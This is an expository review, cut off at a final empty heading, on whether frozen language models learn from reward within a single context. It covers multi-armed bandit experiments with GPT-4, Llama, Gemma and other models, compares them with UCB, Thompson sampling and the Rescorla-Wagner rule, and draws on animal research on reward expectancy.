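# Whether pretrained language models learn from reward feedback within a single context

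## What would it mean for a model to learn from reward within one context?

A large language model is a neural network that produces text piece by piece, each piece depending on the text before it. Training sets the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it turns input into output, which normally stay fixed when the model is used. Yet a model often does better at a task when its input includes its own earlier attempts and their scores. Some researchers call this reinforcement learning, meaning learning from trial and reward, and hold that it happens while the model reads. But the model may only be copying the earlier attempts or following instructions in the feedback.

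A model's context is the text it reads before it produces its next output. A frozen model, whose weights do not change while it works, has only its context to carry what has happened so far, but it can still learn from what is there. *Can Large Language Models Explore In-Context?* (Krishnamurthy, Harris and colleagues, 2024) describes in-context learning as solving a problem by putting its description and the relevant data into the prompt, without updating the model's parameters. For example, if the prompt contains four English words with their French equivalents, then a fifth English word alone, the model will usually supply the French.

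Those examples contain the right answers. In-context reinforcement learning would be harder, because the model would have to improve from a context that contains only its own attempts and the reward for each. Researchers have trained networks specifically to do this, using data from reinforcement-learning programs or expert demonstrations. Whether a general-purpose language model does it without such training is a separate question, and researchers disagree about whether the term applies to these models.

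### The feedback loop

A frozen model retains nothing between calls, so a program around it has to store its past attempts. *Reward Is Enough* (Song, Moeini and colleagues, 2025) describes a simple version of this procedure. One of its tasks is the Game of 24, in which the model must combine four numbers by arithmetic to reach 24. On the first round, the program sends the task with no record of attempts. The model writes an answer, and a scoring function returns a number. The program stores both, with the word "Reward" in front of the number, and on the next round it sends the task again together with everything it has stored. This repeats until the rounds or the space in the context run out. The score can come from a fixed rule, a separately trained scorer, or the same model grading its own work, in which case no outside information enters the loop.

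Because the weights are fixed, Song and colleagues can safely infer that any improvement over the rounds comes only from the growth of the context. For networks trained on many reinforcement-learning tasks, they go further and find only one hypothesis plausible, that the network runs some reinforcement-learning algorithm as it processes the context. It is riskier to say the same of a language model, because its context accumulates past attempts as well as rewards, and every prompt carries an instruction. In one setup, Song and colleagues instructed the model on even rounds to give an answer unlike all the earlier ones, and on odd rounds to produce the best answer it could from its highest-scoring attempts. A model that only followed these instructions would still alternate between trying new answers and returning to good ones.

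In this literature, reward means a number or a right-or-wrong mark that shows how good an attempt was but not how to improve it. Verbal feedback can do both. If a model writes code that fails its tests, a reward of 0 shows only that the attempt failed. An error message about a crash on an empty list also locates the fault, and a critique may recommend a repair. Song and colleagues observe that verbal feedback serves as new explicit instructions for the next attempt, whereas a model given only numbers must find a better answer from the pattern of its past answers. The distinction is not always clear, since a mark of "wrong" on a question with two possible answers also reveals the right one.

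### The bandit task

Much of the research uses a very small task called the multi-armed bandit, named after the slot machine. In the version that Krishnamurthy and colleagues used, each option, or arm, has a fixed probability, unknown to the player, of giving a reward of 1 rather than 0. The player chooses one arm per round and sees only that arm's reward. Their harder instance has five arms, one with a 60% chance of reward and four with a 40% chance. Choosing a wrong arm therefore lowers the average reward for that round by 0.2, and the sum of these losses over a game is called the regret.

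The player has to explore, which means choosing an arm to learn about it, and also to exploit, which means choosing the arm that looks best so far. Suppose a player tries each of the five arms once and from then on only exploits, always picking the arm with the highest average reward. If the best arm returns 0 on its one trial and another arm returns 1, the player never tries the best arm again, because its average stays at 0 while the other arm's average stays above 0. In the five-arm instance, this happens with probability 0.4 × (1 − 0.6⁴), or in about 35% of games. A player can thus respond to every reward and still fail the task, so poor results in a bandit do not show that a model ignores its rewards.

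A language model can play the game through text. Schubert, Jagadish and colleagues (2024), in *In-context learning agents are asymmetric belief updaters*, tested Claude v1.3, an Anthropic model from 2023, this way. Their prompt describes four casinos with two slot machines each, 24 visits to each casino, payouts of half a dollar or nothing, and the goal of maximising the total. It then lists past visits in lines such as "Machine B in Casino 4 delivered 0.5 dollars", names the current casino and its two machines, and asks for a choice. The model answers with a letter, and a program draws the payout, adds the result to the list and gives the model the updated prompt. Schubert and colleagues picked the letters at random, leaving out U and I because they mean something in English, and shuffled the order in which the machines appeared, so that a preference for a letter or position would not be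 mistaken for learning from reward.

How the prompt presents past rewards also matters. Krishnamurthy and colleagues sometimes gave the model the raw list of rounds and sometimes a summary with the number of plays and the average reward for each arm. With the summary, the program has already estimated each arm's worth from its payouts, and the model only has to use the estimates. A good choice from such a prompt is therefore weaker evidence that the model learned anything from the rewards by itself.

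### Reward expectancy

The idea that a learner anticipates reward goes back to experiments on animals, especially the work of the American psychologist Edward Tolman. In Ormrod's (2008) summary, Tolman held that what matters is the organism's expectation of reward, which affects the response that follows. On the older view, a reward strengthens the response that came before it. Tolman's opponents, the stimulus-response theorists, thought that an animal acquires only a tendency to respond to a given situation in a given way.

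Tolman, Ritchie and Kalish (1946), in *Studies in Spatial Learning. I. Orientation and the Short-Cut*, conceded that the two camps had for a time been hard to tell apart. If "this rat expects food at location L" means only that the rat, when hungry, will run down the path on which it learned to find food, then "expectation" means the same as "habit". They therefore changed the definition so that a rat expects food at L if, when a barrier closes the familiar path and other paths lead off in various directions, it takes the one that points straight at L.

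Tolman and colleagues then looked for rats that met the definition. Over four days, 56 rats learned a roundabout route from a circular table to a food box. On the fifth day, the experimenters blocked the route and opened a fan of 12 long paths, ten degrees apart. Of the 53 rats that chose a path, 19 (36%) took the one ending about four inches from where the entrance to the food box had been, compared with about 8% if they had spread evenly over the 12 paths. Only 9% took either of the two paths closest to the old route. Tolman and colleagues acknowledged that a lamp had stood behind the food, so the rats might simply have run towards the light. They replied that the paths on either side, from which the lamp looked much the same, attracted only five rats in all. This is a decent reply, but nearly two-thirds of the rats chose other paths, and Tolman and colleagues could only suppose that more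 training would have changed this. For research on language models, the method is more useful than the percentage, because expectancy and habit can be told apart only in a situation where they predict different behaviour.

An animal's reaction when an expectancy fails can also reveal what it expected. In 1928 the psychologist O. L. Tinklepaugh let monkeys watch him hide a piece of banana under a cup, then secretly replaced it with lettuce. Monkeys that would otherwise eat lettuce often left it alone and searched around the cup. They had apparently expected banana in particular, not just something good to eat.

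A reaction to a swapped reward is better evidence of an expectation than a missing reaction is of no expectation, because a missing reaction may just as easily mean a weak expectation or a poor measurement. In *Quantifying ‘surprise’ in capuchin monkeys (Sapajus apella)*, Smith, Lambert and Seed (2026) dropped food into a small tower in front of 19 capuchins and then revealed a better or a worse food underneath. The swap made no measurable difference to how long the monkeys dug or how quickly they ate, and signs of frustration or delight were too rare to analyse. Yet 15 of these monkeys had taken part in an experiment with a larger box seven years earlier, which did find more searching after a swap. Smith and colleagues suspect, among other things, that the monkeys didn't value raisins, which they get every day, enough to react when they were missing.

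*The power of associative learning and the ontogeny of optimal behaviour* argues that when an animal reacts to missing food, it need not have anything as rich as a mental picture of a banana. Ordinary models of associative learning already compute the difference between the value an animal estimated and the value it got. That difference could itself make the animal search or attack, even though these behaviours look like the results of an explicit prediction. On this account, a single stored number that can be corrected is enough to count as a modest kind of expectation.

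The best-known rule for correcting such a number is the Rescorla-Wagner rule. Siegel and Allan (1996), in *The widespread influence of the Rescorla-Wagner model*, trace it to a conference in 1969 at which Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner presented a theory of Pavlovian conditioning, published in 1972. One puzzle they wanted to explain was blocking. An animal that has learned that a light announces food learns very little about a tone that later sounds together with the light, however often food follows the pair. Leon Kamin, who studied the effect, thought that animals learn about events only so far as the events surprise them, and once the light has announced the food there is no surprise left over for the tone. For a bandit the rule needs only one value V per arm:

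V ← V + a(r − V)

Here r is the reward just received and r − V is the prediction error, the difference between what came and what the learner had predicted. The learning rate a lies between 0 and 1. At a = 1 the value is simply the last reward, and near 0 it hardly moves. Applying the rule n times from a starting value V₀ gives

Vₙ = (1 − a)ⁿV₀ + a[rₙ + (1 − a)rₙ₋₁ + … + (1 − a)ⁿ⁻¹r₁],

which is a weighted average of the starting value and all the rewards so far, with the recent rewards weighing most. To get from values to choices, Schubert and colleagues used the common softmax formula, in which the probability of choosing an arm is proportional to e^(βV). The larger β is, the more strictly choice follows value.

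Reward expectancy can be defined without reference to species as a state that is formed from past rewards, predicts the next reward, can be wrong about it, and guides choice. V meets this definition in any system that actually holds V. But a good fit between the learning rule and a system's choices does not prove that the system holds V, and this problem applies to every learning rule fitted to a language model.

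Whether a model learns from reward within one context matters partly because the answer may bear on whether the model can be frustrated. *Precis of Frustration Theory* (Amsel, 1994) defined primary frustration as a temporary state that results when a response goes unrewarded while a reward is expected. On such a theory, a system that has no expectancy of reward is not frustrated, whatever words it produces after a failure.

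### Three explanations of improvement

If a frozen model's choices improve as the record of attempts and rewards grows, the model may have formed a reward expectancy. This means it uses the record to estimate what each option will bring, and the estimate guides its choice. If so, the improvement depends on the rewards, and changing them while keeping the attempts the same should change the model's choices.

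Another possibility is copying. Language models continue text, and what has appeared often in a text tends to appear again. Psychologists have long had to account for a similar tendency in people. *Social aloofness is associated with non-social explore-exploit decisions*, a 2025 study of human players, includes a "choice kernel", a running score for each option that is updated by the same kind of rule as V but tracks how often the person has chosen the option and ignores reward. Copying alone gives improvement only if good attempts are already in the majority, either through luck or because something has removed the bad ones, as a program does when it keeps only the high-scoring attempts. For that reason, Song and colleagues distinguish such filtering from reinforcement learning and place it closer to learning from demonstrations. The model could also imitate in a subtler way, by continuing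 the record as a learner in such a text would, and tests for expectancy have to account for that as well.

The model may instead follow instructions stated or implied in the feedback. A critique that identifies a mistake and how to fix it gives the model an instruction, and these models have been trained extensively to follow instructions. One good critique can be enough, without a history of rewards. Even when the feedback is only a score, the prompt may include an instruction, such as to try something different after every failure.

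More than one of these explanations can be true of the same language model on the same task. Research on people routinely allows for such mixtures. For example, *Learning from imagined experiences via an endogenous prediction error* (2025) fitted five models to its participants' choices: a Rescorla-Wagner model, a pure repetition model, a combination of the two, a model that stays after a win and shifts after a loss, and a model that learns nothing.

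### A worked example

Suppose a record shows that arm B was chosen once, with a reward of 1, and arm A was then chosen five times, with rewards of 0, 0, 1, 0 and 0. If both values start at 0.5 and a is 0.5, the single reward raises B's value to 0.75, while A's value moves to 0.25, 0.125, 0.5625, 0.281 and finally 0.141. A player who always takes the arm with the higher value picks B. A player who uses the softmax formula picks B with a probability of about 95% if β = 5 and 65% if β = 1. A player who copies the most common choice in the record picks A, because it appears in five of the six lines.

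The record thus separates expectancy from plain copying, but copying by frequency is an easy opponent to beat. *Ten simple rules for the computational modeling of behavioral data*, a guide for psychologists, warns against straw men and asks that rival models have a genuine chance of matching the behaviour. A better rival here is the stay-after-a-win, shift-after-a-loss player, who holds no value for either arm and remembers only the last round. The last choice of A paid nothing, so this player also moves to B. Other records do better or worse at telling the three apart:

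| Record (B once, then A five times) | Value of A | Value of B | Higher value | Commonest choice | Stay or shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B: 1; A: 0, 0, 1, 0, 0 | 0.14 | 0.75 | B | A | B |
| B: 0; A: 1, 1, 0, 1, 1 | 0.86 | 0.25 | A | A | A |
| B: 0; A: 1, 1, 1, 1, 0 | 0.48 | 0.25 | A | A | B |

The order of the choices also matters. If B had come last in the top record, the values of A and B would be the same as before, but a choice kernel that starts at zero with a rate of 0.5 would end at 0.48 for A and 0.50 for B. A copier with a short memory would then lean towards B, as all the others do. The numbers alone contain no advice, so to test for following the text, one could add a remark that A has just come back from repair and now pays every time. The remark would favour A, while the rewards in the top record would still favour B.

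Most histories from ordinary play resemble the middle row. A player who is doing reasonably well chooses the better arm more often, so the arm with the higher value also appears most often in the record and usually gave the most recent reward. All three players then choose the same arm, so a rising curve of correct choices is consistent with any of them.

Experimenters who want to separate the effects of repetition and value have to design a task in which the two differ. *Characterizing Human Habits in the Lab* did this with geometric shapes worth fixed numbers of points. A pentagon and a circle were both worth five, but the shapes were paired so that someone maximizing points would choose the pentagon 30 times in a training session and the circle ten times. If that person later prefers the pentagon to the circle, the points cannot be the reason. This is easier to test with a frozen model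 than with a person, because the model's record of past choices is only text and the experimenter can write whatever history the test requires.

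## Can models find the best option in a bandit task?

In 2024, models mostly didn't find the best arm. Krishnamurthy and colleagues had the June 2023 versions of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and the 13-billion-parameter chat version of Meta's Llama 2 play the five-arm game for 100 rounds or more. In all but one combination of model and prompt, the model either dropped the best arm early in a good share of its games or never settled on it. These models are now old, and newer ones have overturned the part of the result about arithmetic. The part about exploring still holds for some newer models, most of them small, but hasn't been tested on the strongest ones.

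### Greedy, UCB and Thompson sampling

Krishnamurthy and colleagues compared the models with three short programs. One of them, greedy, tries every arm once and then always picks the arm with the highest average reward so far. The first five pulls are enough to make it abandon the best arm for good in about 35% of games. In 1,000 simulated games of 100 rounds, greedy ignored the best arm for the whole second half 48% of the time. The additional failures must come from games in which the best arm was still in contention after the first five pulls but fell behind later. On an easier game, with one arm that pays 75% of the time and three that pay 25%, the first four pulls rule out the best arm in 0.25 × (1 − 0.75³), or 14%, of games, and the simulated failure rate was 19%.

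The Upper Confidence Bound algorithm, or UCB, avoids most of these failures by giving an arm extra credit when the player knows little about it. It picks the arm with the highest value of

average reward so far + √(C/n),

where n is the number of times the player has chosen that arm and C sets the size of the bonus. With C = 1, the value in these simulations, an arm that paid 0 on its only trial scores 0 + 1 = 1. An arm that paid four times out of ten scores 0.4 + 0.32 = 0.72. UCB therefore goes back to the arm that failed once, which greedy would never do. Nie, Su and colleagues (2024), in *EVOLvE*, use a bonus of α√(log t / n), where t is the number of rounds so far and α is a constant. The bonus of a neglected arm then creeps upwards for as long as the player ignores it, until the algorithm has to try it again.

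Thompson sampling, which dates from 1933, explores through random draws. It keeps a probability distribution over each arm's reward rate. Every round, it draws one rate from each distribution and picks the arm with the highest draw. If all rates between 0 and 1 start out equally likely, a single reward of 0 changes that arm's distribution to one with density 2(1 − x), which still gives a 25% probability that the rate is above 0.5. The arm can therefore still be picked, but less often as failures accumulate.

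Besides an estimated value for each arm, UCB uses the number of trials behind each average, and Thompson sampling uses the spread of its estimates. The single number V in the Rescorla-Wagner rule records neither the trial count nor the spread. A model could therefore have a reward expectancy for every arm, choose arms based on those expectancies, and still behave like the greedy algorithm.

In the five-arm game, a player who never returns to the best arm adds 0.2 to its regret every round, or about 100 over 500 rounds. The regret of UCB and Thompson sampling provably grows much more slowly, roughly with the logarithm of the number of rounds, so their average regret per round shrinks towards zero. Nie and colleagues expect the same of any good player.

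### Why total reward misleads

Total reward is a poor way to score a model in experiments this small. Over 100 rounds, a player who always picks the best arm earns 60 points on average, and one who always picks a wrong arm earns 40. Luck typically moves the total of a single game by about five points. Each round requires a call to the model, so Krishnamurthy and colleagues could run only ten games per prompt with GPT-4 and 20 with GPT-3.5.

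They looked instead for two patterns of play that lead to poor results in the long run. In a suffix failure, the player never chooses the best arm again after some round. They counted the games in which the player never chose the best arm in the second half. A player who has stopped choosing an arm gets no new evidence in its favour, so playing for longer is unlikely to help. In a uniform-like failure, the player keeps choosing all the arms about equally often and makes no use of what it has found out. To measure this, they multiplied the share of rounds that went to the least-chosen arm by the number of arms. The result is 1 if the choices are perfectly even and 0 if the player never chose some arm. A value that stays high as the game goes on suggests a uniform-like failure.

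The table gives their results for 100 rounds of the five-arm game. On the reward scale, 0 is the expected result of playing only wrong arms and 1 is the expected result of playing only the best arm.

| Player | Suffix failures | Evenness of choices | Rounds on the arm with the top average | Median reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCB | 2% | 0.18 | 76% | 0.55 |
| Thompson sampling | 1% | 0.28 | 62% | 0.47 |
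| Greedy rule | 48% | 0.05 | 100% | 0.40 |
| GPT-4, basic prompt | 50% | 0.03 | 52% | 0.63 |
| GPT-4, basic prompt with averages | 60% | 0.07 | 99% | 0.60 |
| GPT-4, hint, averages and reasoning | 30% | 0.09 | 93% | 0.68 |
| As above, answering with probabilities | 0% | 0.49 | 49% | 0.37 |
| GPT-4, hint, averages and reasoning, with a second reminder to reason | 0% | 0.33 | 69% | 0.47 |

With the basic prompt, GPT-4 earned more reward than UCB, although in half of its games it never chose the best arm in the last 50 rounds. In most of the other games it found the best arm early and stayed with it, which earns more over 100 rounds than careful exploration does. But when Krishnamurthy and colleagues ran the same prompt in 20 games of 500 rounds, GPT-4 had suffix failures in more than 60% of them and earned far less reward than UCB or Thompson sampling.

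GPT-3.5 did worse than GPT-4, and Llama 2 did worse still. On the easier four-arm game, where the arms were buttons, GPT-4 had no suffix failures under any prompt, though it played only three games per prompt. A greedy algorithm also does well on that game, so success there is weak evidence that a model explores.

### The prompt that worked

The 32 prompt designs came from five two-way choices. The arms were either coloured buttons or advertisements, and the prompt either hinted at the need to explore or was neutral. The history was given as a raw list of rounds or as a count and an average for each arm. The model had to name one arm or give a probability for each, and it either answered at once or reasoned in writing first. The basic prompt used buttons, gave no hint, listed the raw history, and asked for one arm without written reasoning.

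*DORA Explorer* (Gurjar, Ishmam and Marino, 2026) describes the outcome as one success among 32 prompt designs. This slightly oversimplifies the result. GPT-4 was the only model that came close to playing well, and its main experiment covered only ten representative configurations because the model was slow and expensive.

The successful prompt combined a hint, the averages and written reasoning. The hint, which opened the prompt, told GPT-4 outright that it was a bandit algorithm. GPT-4's training data presumably included a good deal about bandit algorithms, and Krishnamurthy and colleagues used hints partly to draw on such knowledge. So even here, GPT-4 may have succeeded as much by following the text as by learning from the rewards.

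It was also fragile. GPT-4 often skipped the reasoning when only the opening instructions asked for it, so the winning prompt repeated the request at the end. GPT-4 had suffix failures in three of ten games without the repetition and in none of ten with it. That difference could easily be luck, so Krishnamurthy and colleagues ran the winning prompt again for 40 games of 200 rounds. Only one game (3%) had a suffix failure. GPT-4 still spread its choices a little more evenly than Thompson sampling, but its reward was comparable.

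They then gave GPT-4 the raw list in place of the averages, changing nothing else, and suffix failures rose to 12%, or five games in 40. This is weaker evidence than is usually assumed that GPT-4 could explore only if somebody else summarised its history. If the two prompts were equally good, at least five of the six failures across both would still fall on the raw list about one time in ten. The raw-list version also had the higher median reward, 0.65 against 0.54, and apart from its failed games its play looked much like UCB. Without the hint and the reasoning, GPT-4 had suffix failures in six games out of ten with the averages and five out of ten with the list.

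### What the outside summary does

When the prompt contains averages, the model only has to compare five numbers and decide whether to trust them. GPT-4 could certainly compare them, since it picked the arm with the highest average in 99% of rounds when the averages were added to the basic prompt. It therefore played almost exactly like a greedy algorithm and had suffix failures at a similar rate. With the raw list, it picked the arm with the highest average in only 52% of rounds. Its other choices were hardly useful exploration, because half of its games still ended without it choosing the best arm.

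The most successful runs are therefore the least informative about reward expectancy, because a program, not GPT-4, calculated the estimates. Only the runs with a raw list could show GPT-4 forming its own estimates, and in 2024 it did passably on these only when it had a hint and could reason in writing.

Nie and colleagues call a way of presenting the history sufficient if, in the long run, the best player who sees only this presentation does as well as the best player who sees the full record. Counts and averages are sufficient in an ordinary bandit. An ideal player would therefore do equally well with the list and the summary, so any difference in how well a model plays with each measures how badly it handles the list.

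Their own tests cover a much wider range of games, with five or 20 arms, small and large gaps between the arms, and names from the meaningless "Video AA" to "Supreme Sylvan Sandals". In one condition, the program supplies the average and the bonus in the UCB formula for every arm, so the model only has to add the two numbers and find the largest sum. This kind of help improved play over the raw list. They also trained models on games played by UCB, after which a small model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, came close to UCB on film recommendation. But that training changes the weights, so the result shows what a language model can learn to do, not what a frozen general-purpose model does with rewards in its context.

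Krishnamurthy and colleagues also mention work from the same period by Park and colleagues, who got GPT-4 and GPT-4o to succeed on the hard five-arm game. They asked the models for reasoning and probabilities, and presented the history with importance weights, a standard correction for seeing some arms more often than others. Here too, a program had processed the rewards before the model saw them. Without the weights, GPT-4o had suffix failures and GPT-4 spread its choices too evenly.

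Krishnamurthy and colleagues tried to diagnose GPT-3.5 from single choices, which would avoid the need to run whole games. They gave it 30-round histories produced by other players and asked for the next move. The model's choices depended heavily on which player had produced the history, and so did the bandit algorithms' choices. UCB picked a least-tried arm in 46% of cases when the history came from random choices, but in only 9% when it came from UCB itself. A choice that looks too cautious or too adventurous may therefore just reflect the history the player was given.

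### Newer models can do the averaging

Harris and Slivkins (2025), in *Should You Use Your Large Language Model to Explore or Exploit?*, tested exploration and exploitation separately. To test exploitation, they showed a model a raw list of all five arms' rewards from every round, so it had no need to explore, and asked it to pick the arm with the highest average. A later version of the study includes three reasoning models from OpenAI's GPT-5 family, which work through a problem before they answer.

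GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did badly, and they got worse as the list grew longer and the gap between the top two arms shrank. GPT-5-mini made no mistakes at any list length or gap size. Harris and Slivkins think the older models' weakness partly explains why they failed at full bandit games. This seems right, but GPT-4 also failed when it was given precomputed averages, so the weakness cannot be the whole explanation.

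So the 2024 finding that models need a program to average rewards for them no longer holds in general. But the prompt specified which quantity GPT-5-mini should find, and a model that can reason at length can find it by counting. The result shows that such a model can turn a list of rewards into values, but not that it would do so without being asked or act on those values when playing the game itself.

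Averaging also gets harder when the best choice changes with the situation. In a contextual bandit, each round comes with a description, such as the age and occupation of a person who wants a film. The reward depends on both the description and the choice, so an average for each arm is of little use. Harris and Slivkins gave models 200 past rounds from a film-recommendation task and asked for the best film for a new user. Across 500 users, GPT-5.2's picks averaged 3.46 points out of 5, or 3.83 when a program first selected the ten most similar past cases. Linear regression, which fits a weighted sum to the data, reached 4.06. In another of their tasks, the rewards followed no linear pattern and the descriptions were in words (a bear in the room, a green button in the morning). Linear regression was right only 70% of the time on this task, and GPT-5.2 did worse.

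In *When Do We Need LLMs?*, Berdica, Acero and colleagues (2026) had a language model predict each arm's reward several times. A program then chose an arm by applying a rule like UCB to the mean and spread of the predictions. The models were Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, both from 2024. When the reward depended on the meaning of a text, one version of this method had a total regret of 2.6, against 10.2 for a standard numerical algorithm. When the reward was a simple linear function of numbers, the numerical algorithm had the lowest regret. Berdica and colleagues also found that lightweight numerical methods, given the text as vectors, matched or beat the language models on accuracy overall. The language model's predictions resemble a reward expectancy put into words, and they were good enough to guide choices. But the model made them because the program prompted it to, and it did not choose the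 arms itself.

### Exploring is still the weak point

Models' tendency to settle too early has persisted more than their trouble with averages. *Exploration with Foundation Models* (2025) tested GPT-4 and other models on games with three and five arms. It reports that the models often committed early to a worse arm unless they were explicitly told to explore, and that this instruction lowered regret considerably. This agrees with the 2024 results, and again means that the exploration was partly due to the person who wrote the prompt.

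Gurjar and colleagues ran the full game for 500 rounds on Llama 3.1 8B, a small Meta model from 2024, with 20 games per setting. They varied the temperature, which controls how random the model's output is. At temperature 0, the model always picks the most likely continuation.

| Player | Suffix failures | Rounds on the best arm | Total regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCB | 1% | 82% | 17.6 |
| Thompson sampling | 0% | 74% | 25.7 |
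| Greedy rule | 47% | 52% | 48.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, temperature 0 | 90% | 10% | 90.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, temperature 1 | 85% | 13% | 86.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, temperature 1.5 | 0% | 68% | 34.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B with DORA | 0% | 70% | 28.7 |

At low temperatures, Llama played much worse than a greedy player would, though Gurjar and colleagues call its play overly greedy. With five arms, as in the game they adapted, a player choosing at random would have a regret of 80. The figures for temperature 0 fit a simpler description, in which Llama picked an arm in the first round and repeated it for all 500, and that arm happened to be the best in two games out of 20. Nothing in this behaviour suggests a response to reward, since copying the previous line would produce the same record.

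At a temperature of 1.5, the same model chose the best arm in 68% of rounds. Random choice would give 20%, and copying by frequency would do no better on average because it does not favour the best arm. A player who stays after a win and otherwise moves to another arm at random would reach about 27%, staying with the best arm for an average of 2.5 rounds at a time and with each of the others for 1.7. Llama's choices must therefore have depended on rewards from before the last round. This dependence could not appear at low temperatures, because the model's context never included rewards from the other arms.

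Gurjar and colleagues propose DORA, a method that controls exploration from outside the model. It asks the model for a list of possible actions and scores each by the probability the model assigns to its wording. It then picks among them almost at random early in the game and follows the scores more strictly as the game goes on. This brought Llama's performance close to that of Thompson sampling without changing its weights. But raising the temperature from 0 to 1.5 alone gives most of the same improvement, and 20 games are too few to draw a firm conclusion from the remaining six-point difference. The researchers also set a fixed schedule for shifting from exploring to exploiting, so the result is not evidence that the model can determine when to stop exploring.

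Newer models differ in how much they explore. *Semantic Bandits* (2026) tested models on five-arm games and varied the names of the arms. In the abstract version, Qwen3-32B had tried 1.1 arms on average by the ninth turn, and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite had tried about three. Gemini had tried more than four when the arms were crops or clothes. Nine turns are too few to count suffix failures, but an average of 1.1 arms means that Qwen3-32B had not begun to explore in most games.

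Language models are better at exploring when they don't have to learn from rewards. Harris and Slivkins asked models to pick a small, varied set of films from a list of 1,682, without knowing the user's taste, and then ran UCB on that set for 1,000 rounds. UCB earned an average of 735 points with ten films chosen by Mistral-7B, compared with 570 with ten random films. Mistral-7B chose the films using what it already knew about them, and only UCB learned from the rewards.

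It is unclear whether the strongest recent models still settle too early, because none of these studies ran GPT-5-mini, GPT-5.2 or a newer frontier model through the full hard five-arm game. Cost is part of the reason, since twenty games of 500 rounds take 10,000 calls. Harris and Slivkins found GPT-5.2 too expensive, and its smaller variants too slow, for their larger experiments. GPT-5-mini's perfect score doesn't show that it would play the full game well, because a model that averages without error can still write off the best arm after one unlucky trial. To play well, it would also have to notice that the arm's low average comes from a single pull and try it again.

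## What rule do a model's choices follow?

A model that drops the best arm too early may still be learning from its rewards, as the greedy algorithm does, or it may just be repeating itself. Regret does not distinguish these cases because it depends only on which arms the model chose. Researchers have therefore compared individual choices with the record of earlier choices and rewards. In some experiments they wrote the record themselves, so that copying earlier choices would lead to a different arm than following the rewards. More often they let the model play and then looked for a mathematical rule that predicts its choices.

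### Repeating the commonest choice

Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, wrote such records for Gemma 2, a family of Google models from 2024. They started a history with random choices among ten arms, then repeated the last choice up to 100 times. The model then picked the next arm, and the researchers noted whether it took the most frequent arm, the arm with the best rewards so far, or another.

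The smallest model, with 2 billion weights, took the most frequent arm 96% of the time, even when that arm gave low rewards. The largest, with 27 billion, did so only 14% of the time and tended to take the arm with the best rewards. The repeated arm was also the latest one in the record, so a model that copied only the previous line would make much the same choices as the small model. But the number of repetitions mattered too, since the small model became more certain of the arm the more often it appeared. The large model became less certain of the arm as it was repeated.

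This is good evidence that copying can override reward, but doesn't always. Two models from the same family followed different rules on the same kind of record, so a finding about one language model may not hold even for another in its family. Schmied and colleagues suspect that the bias toward copying comes from pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to continue existing text, because programs that learn by imitating a demonstrator's actions show a similar bias.

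The larger models had the opposite weakness and explored too little. In games of 50 rounds with ten arms, the 9- and 27-billion-parameter models tried 6.5 arms on average when they reasoned in writing, and the smallest tried four. Without written reasoning, all three tried only about a quarter of the arms, with hardly any new ones after the tenth round. When a program tried every arm once on the model's behalf, the largest model nearly matched UCB, which suggests that it could use rewards well once it had them.

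In another test, the researchers told the largest model to write out the UCB algorithm, calculate the value of each arm, and act on the result. It identified the right arm in 87% of its calculations. Even after a correct calculation, it took what they call the greedy action in 58% of cases and the optimal one in only 21% (the paper's introduction puts the greedy share at 64%). They call this failure to act on correct calculations the knowing-doing gap.

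The gap is narrower than its name implies. The optimal action is the arm with the highest UCB value, and the greedy action is the highest-valued arm among those the model has already tried. The two can differ only when an untried arm has the highest value. An untried arm usually keeps its high value until the model picks it, so reluctance to try a single arm can be counted again in round after round. When the model chose among arms it had already tried, it did act on the values it had calculated. Still, the result is a reason for caution when looking for reward expectancy in a model's written reasoning, because a written estimate counts as an expectancy only if it guides the choice.

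Training on bandit games changes these habits but does not remove them. Reinforcement learning that updated the weights cut choices of the most frequent arm from 70% to 35% in records with at most ten repetitions, but the share stayed high in records with many more repetitions. In *When Greedy Wins*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained two small Qwen 2.5 models to perform about as well as UCB. They found that much of the gain came from greedier play, and that the trained models were more likely than the untrained ones to stop exploring too early.

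### The names of the options

A bandit algorithm distinguishes arms only by their rewards, but a language model can also use their names. The main experiments in *Semantic Bandits* used three arms with rewards of 75, 50 and 25, which did not vary in the simplest version. In the helpful condition, the arm with a reward of 75 might be named "Highest" and the one with a reward of 25 "Lowest". The misleading condition swapped these two names. Other names drew on knowledge of the world, such as "Productive Grassland" and "Arid Desert". The prompt summarised the history as an average reward for each arm.

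The table gives the regret in some of these games, scaled so that 0 means always choosing the best arm and 1 means always choosing the worst. UCB, which does not use names, had a regret of 0.15.

| Model, setting and type of name | Random strings | Helpful names | Misleading names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, bandit, ranks | 0.16 | 0.00 | 0.79 |
| OLMo-3.1-32B, clothing, ranks | 0.47 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
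| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, clothing, ranks | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.22 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, clothing, world knowledge | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.56 |

Each condition had only ten runs, so the exact figures are uncertain, but a change from 0.00 to 1.00 is hard to attribute to chance. Gemini mostly ignored the names, except when recommending clothes to a user whose tastes and climate the prompt described.

OLMo chose the worst arm practically every time, so it never saw a better reward, and its score of 1.00 therefore can't show that it is indifferent to reward. The Rescorla-Wagner rule can describe this behaviour if the arms' names set their starting values. The rule updates an arm's value only when the player chooses that arm and sees its reward, so an arm called "Lowest" keeps its low value for as long as the player avoids it. A model that forms no values and just follows the names as if they were advice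 would make the same choices. An experimenter could distinguish these explanations by making the model try the misnamed arm once and checking whether it chooses that arm again after a reward of 75.

In a related experiment, the researchers made the model begin with the arm whose name it favoured, returned a reward between −2 and 2, and recorded whether it then tried a different arm. Qwen3 and OLMo were much more likely to switch after a negative reward than after a positive one, while the size of the reward had no consistent effect. Gemini showed this pattern only in the clothing task with world-knowledge names.

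*Semantic Bandits* attributes the effect to the models' expectation, learned from their training text, about the usual scale of rewards. This is plausible because a greedy learner whose values all start at zero would stay after any positive reward and leave after any negative one. However, a player who merely stays after a win and shifts after a loss would do the same. Warning the models in the prompt that the names might mislead raised exploration slightly, and adding an instruction to explore raised it a lot.

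### How researchers fit a rule to choices

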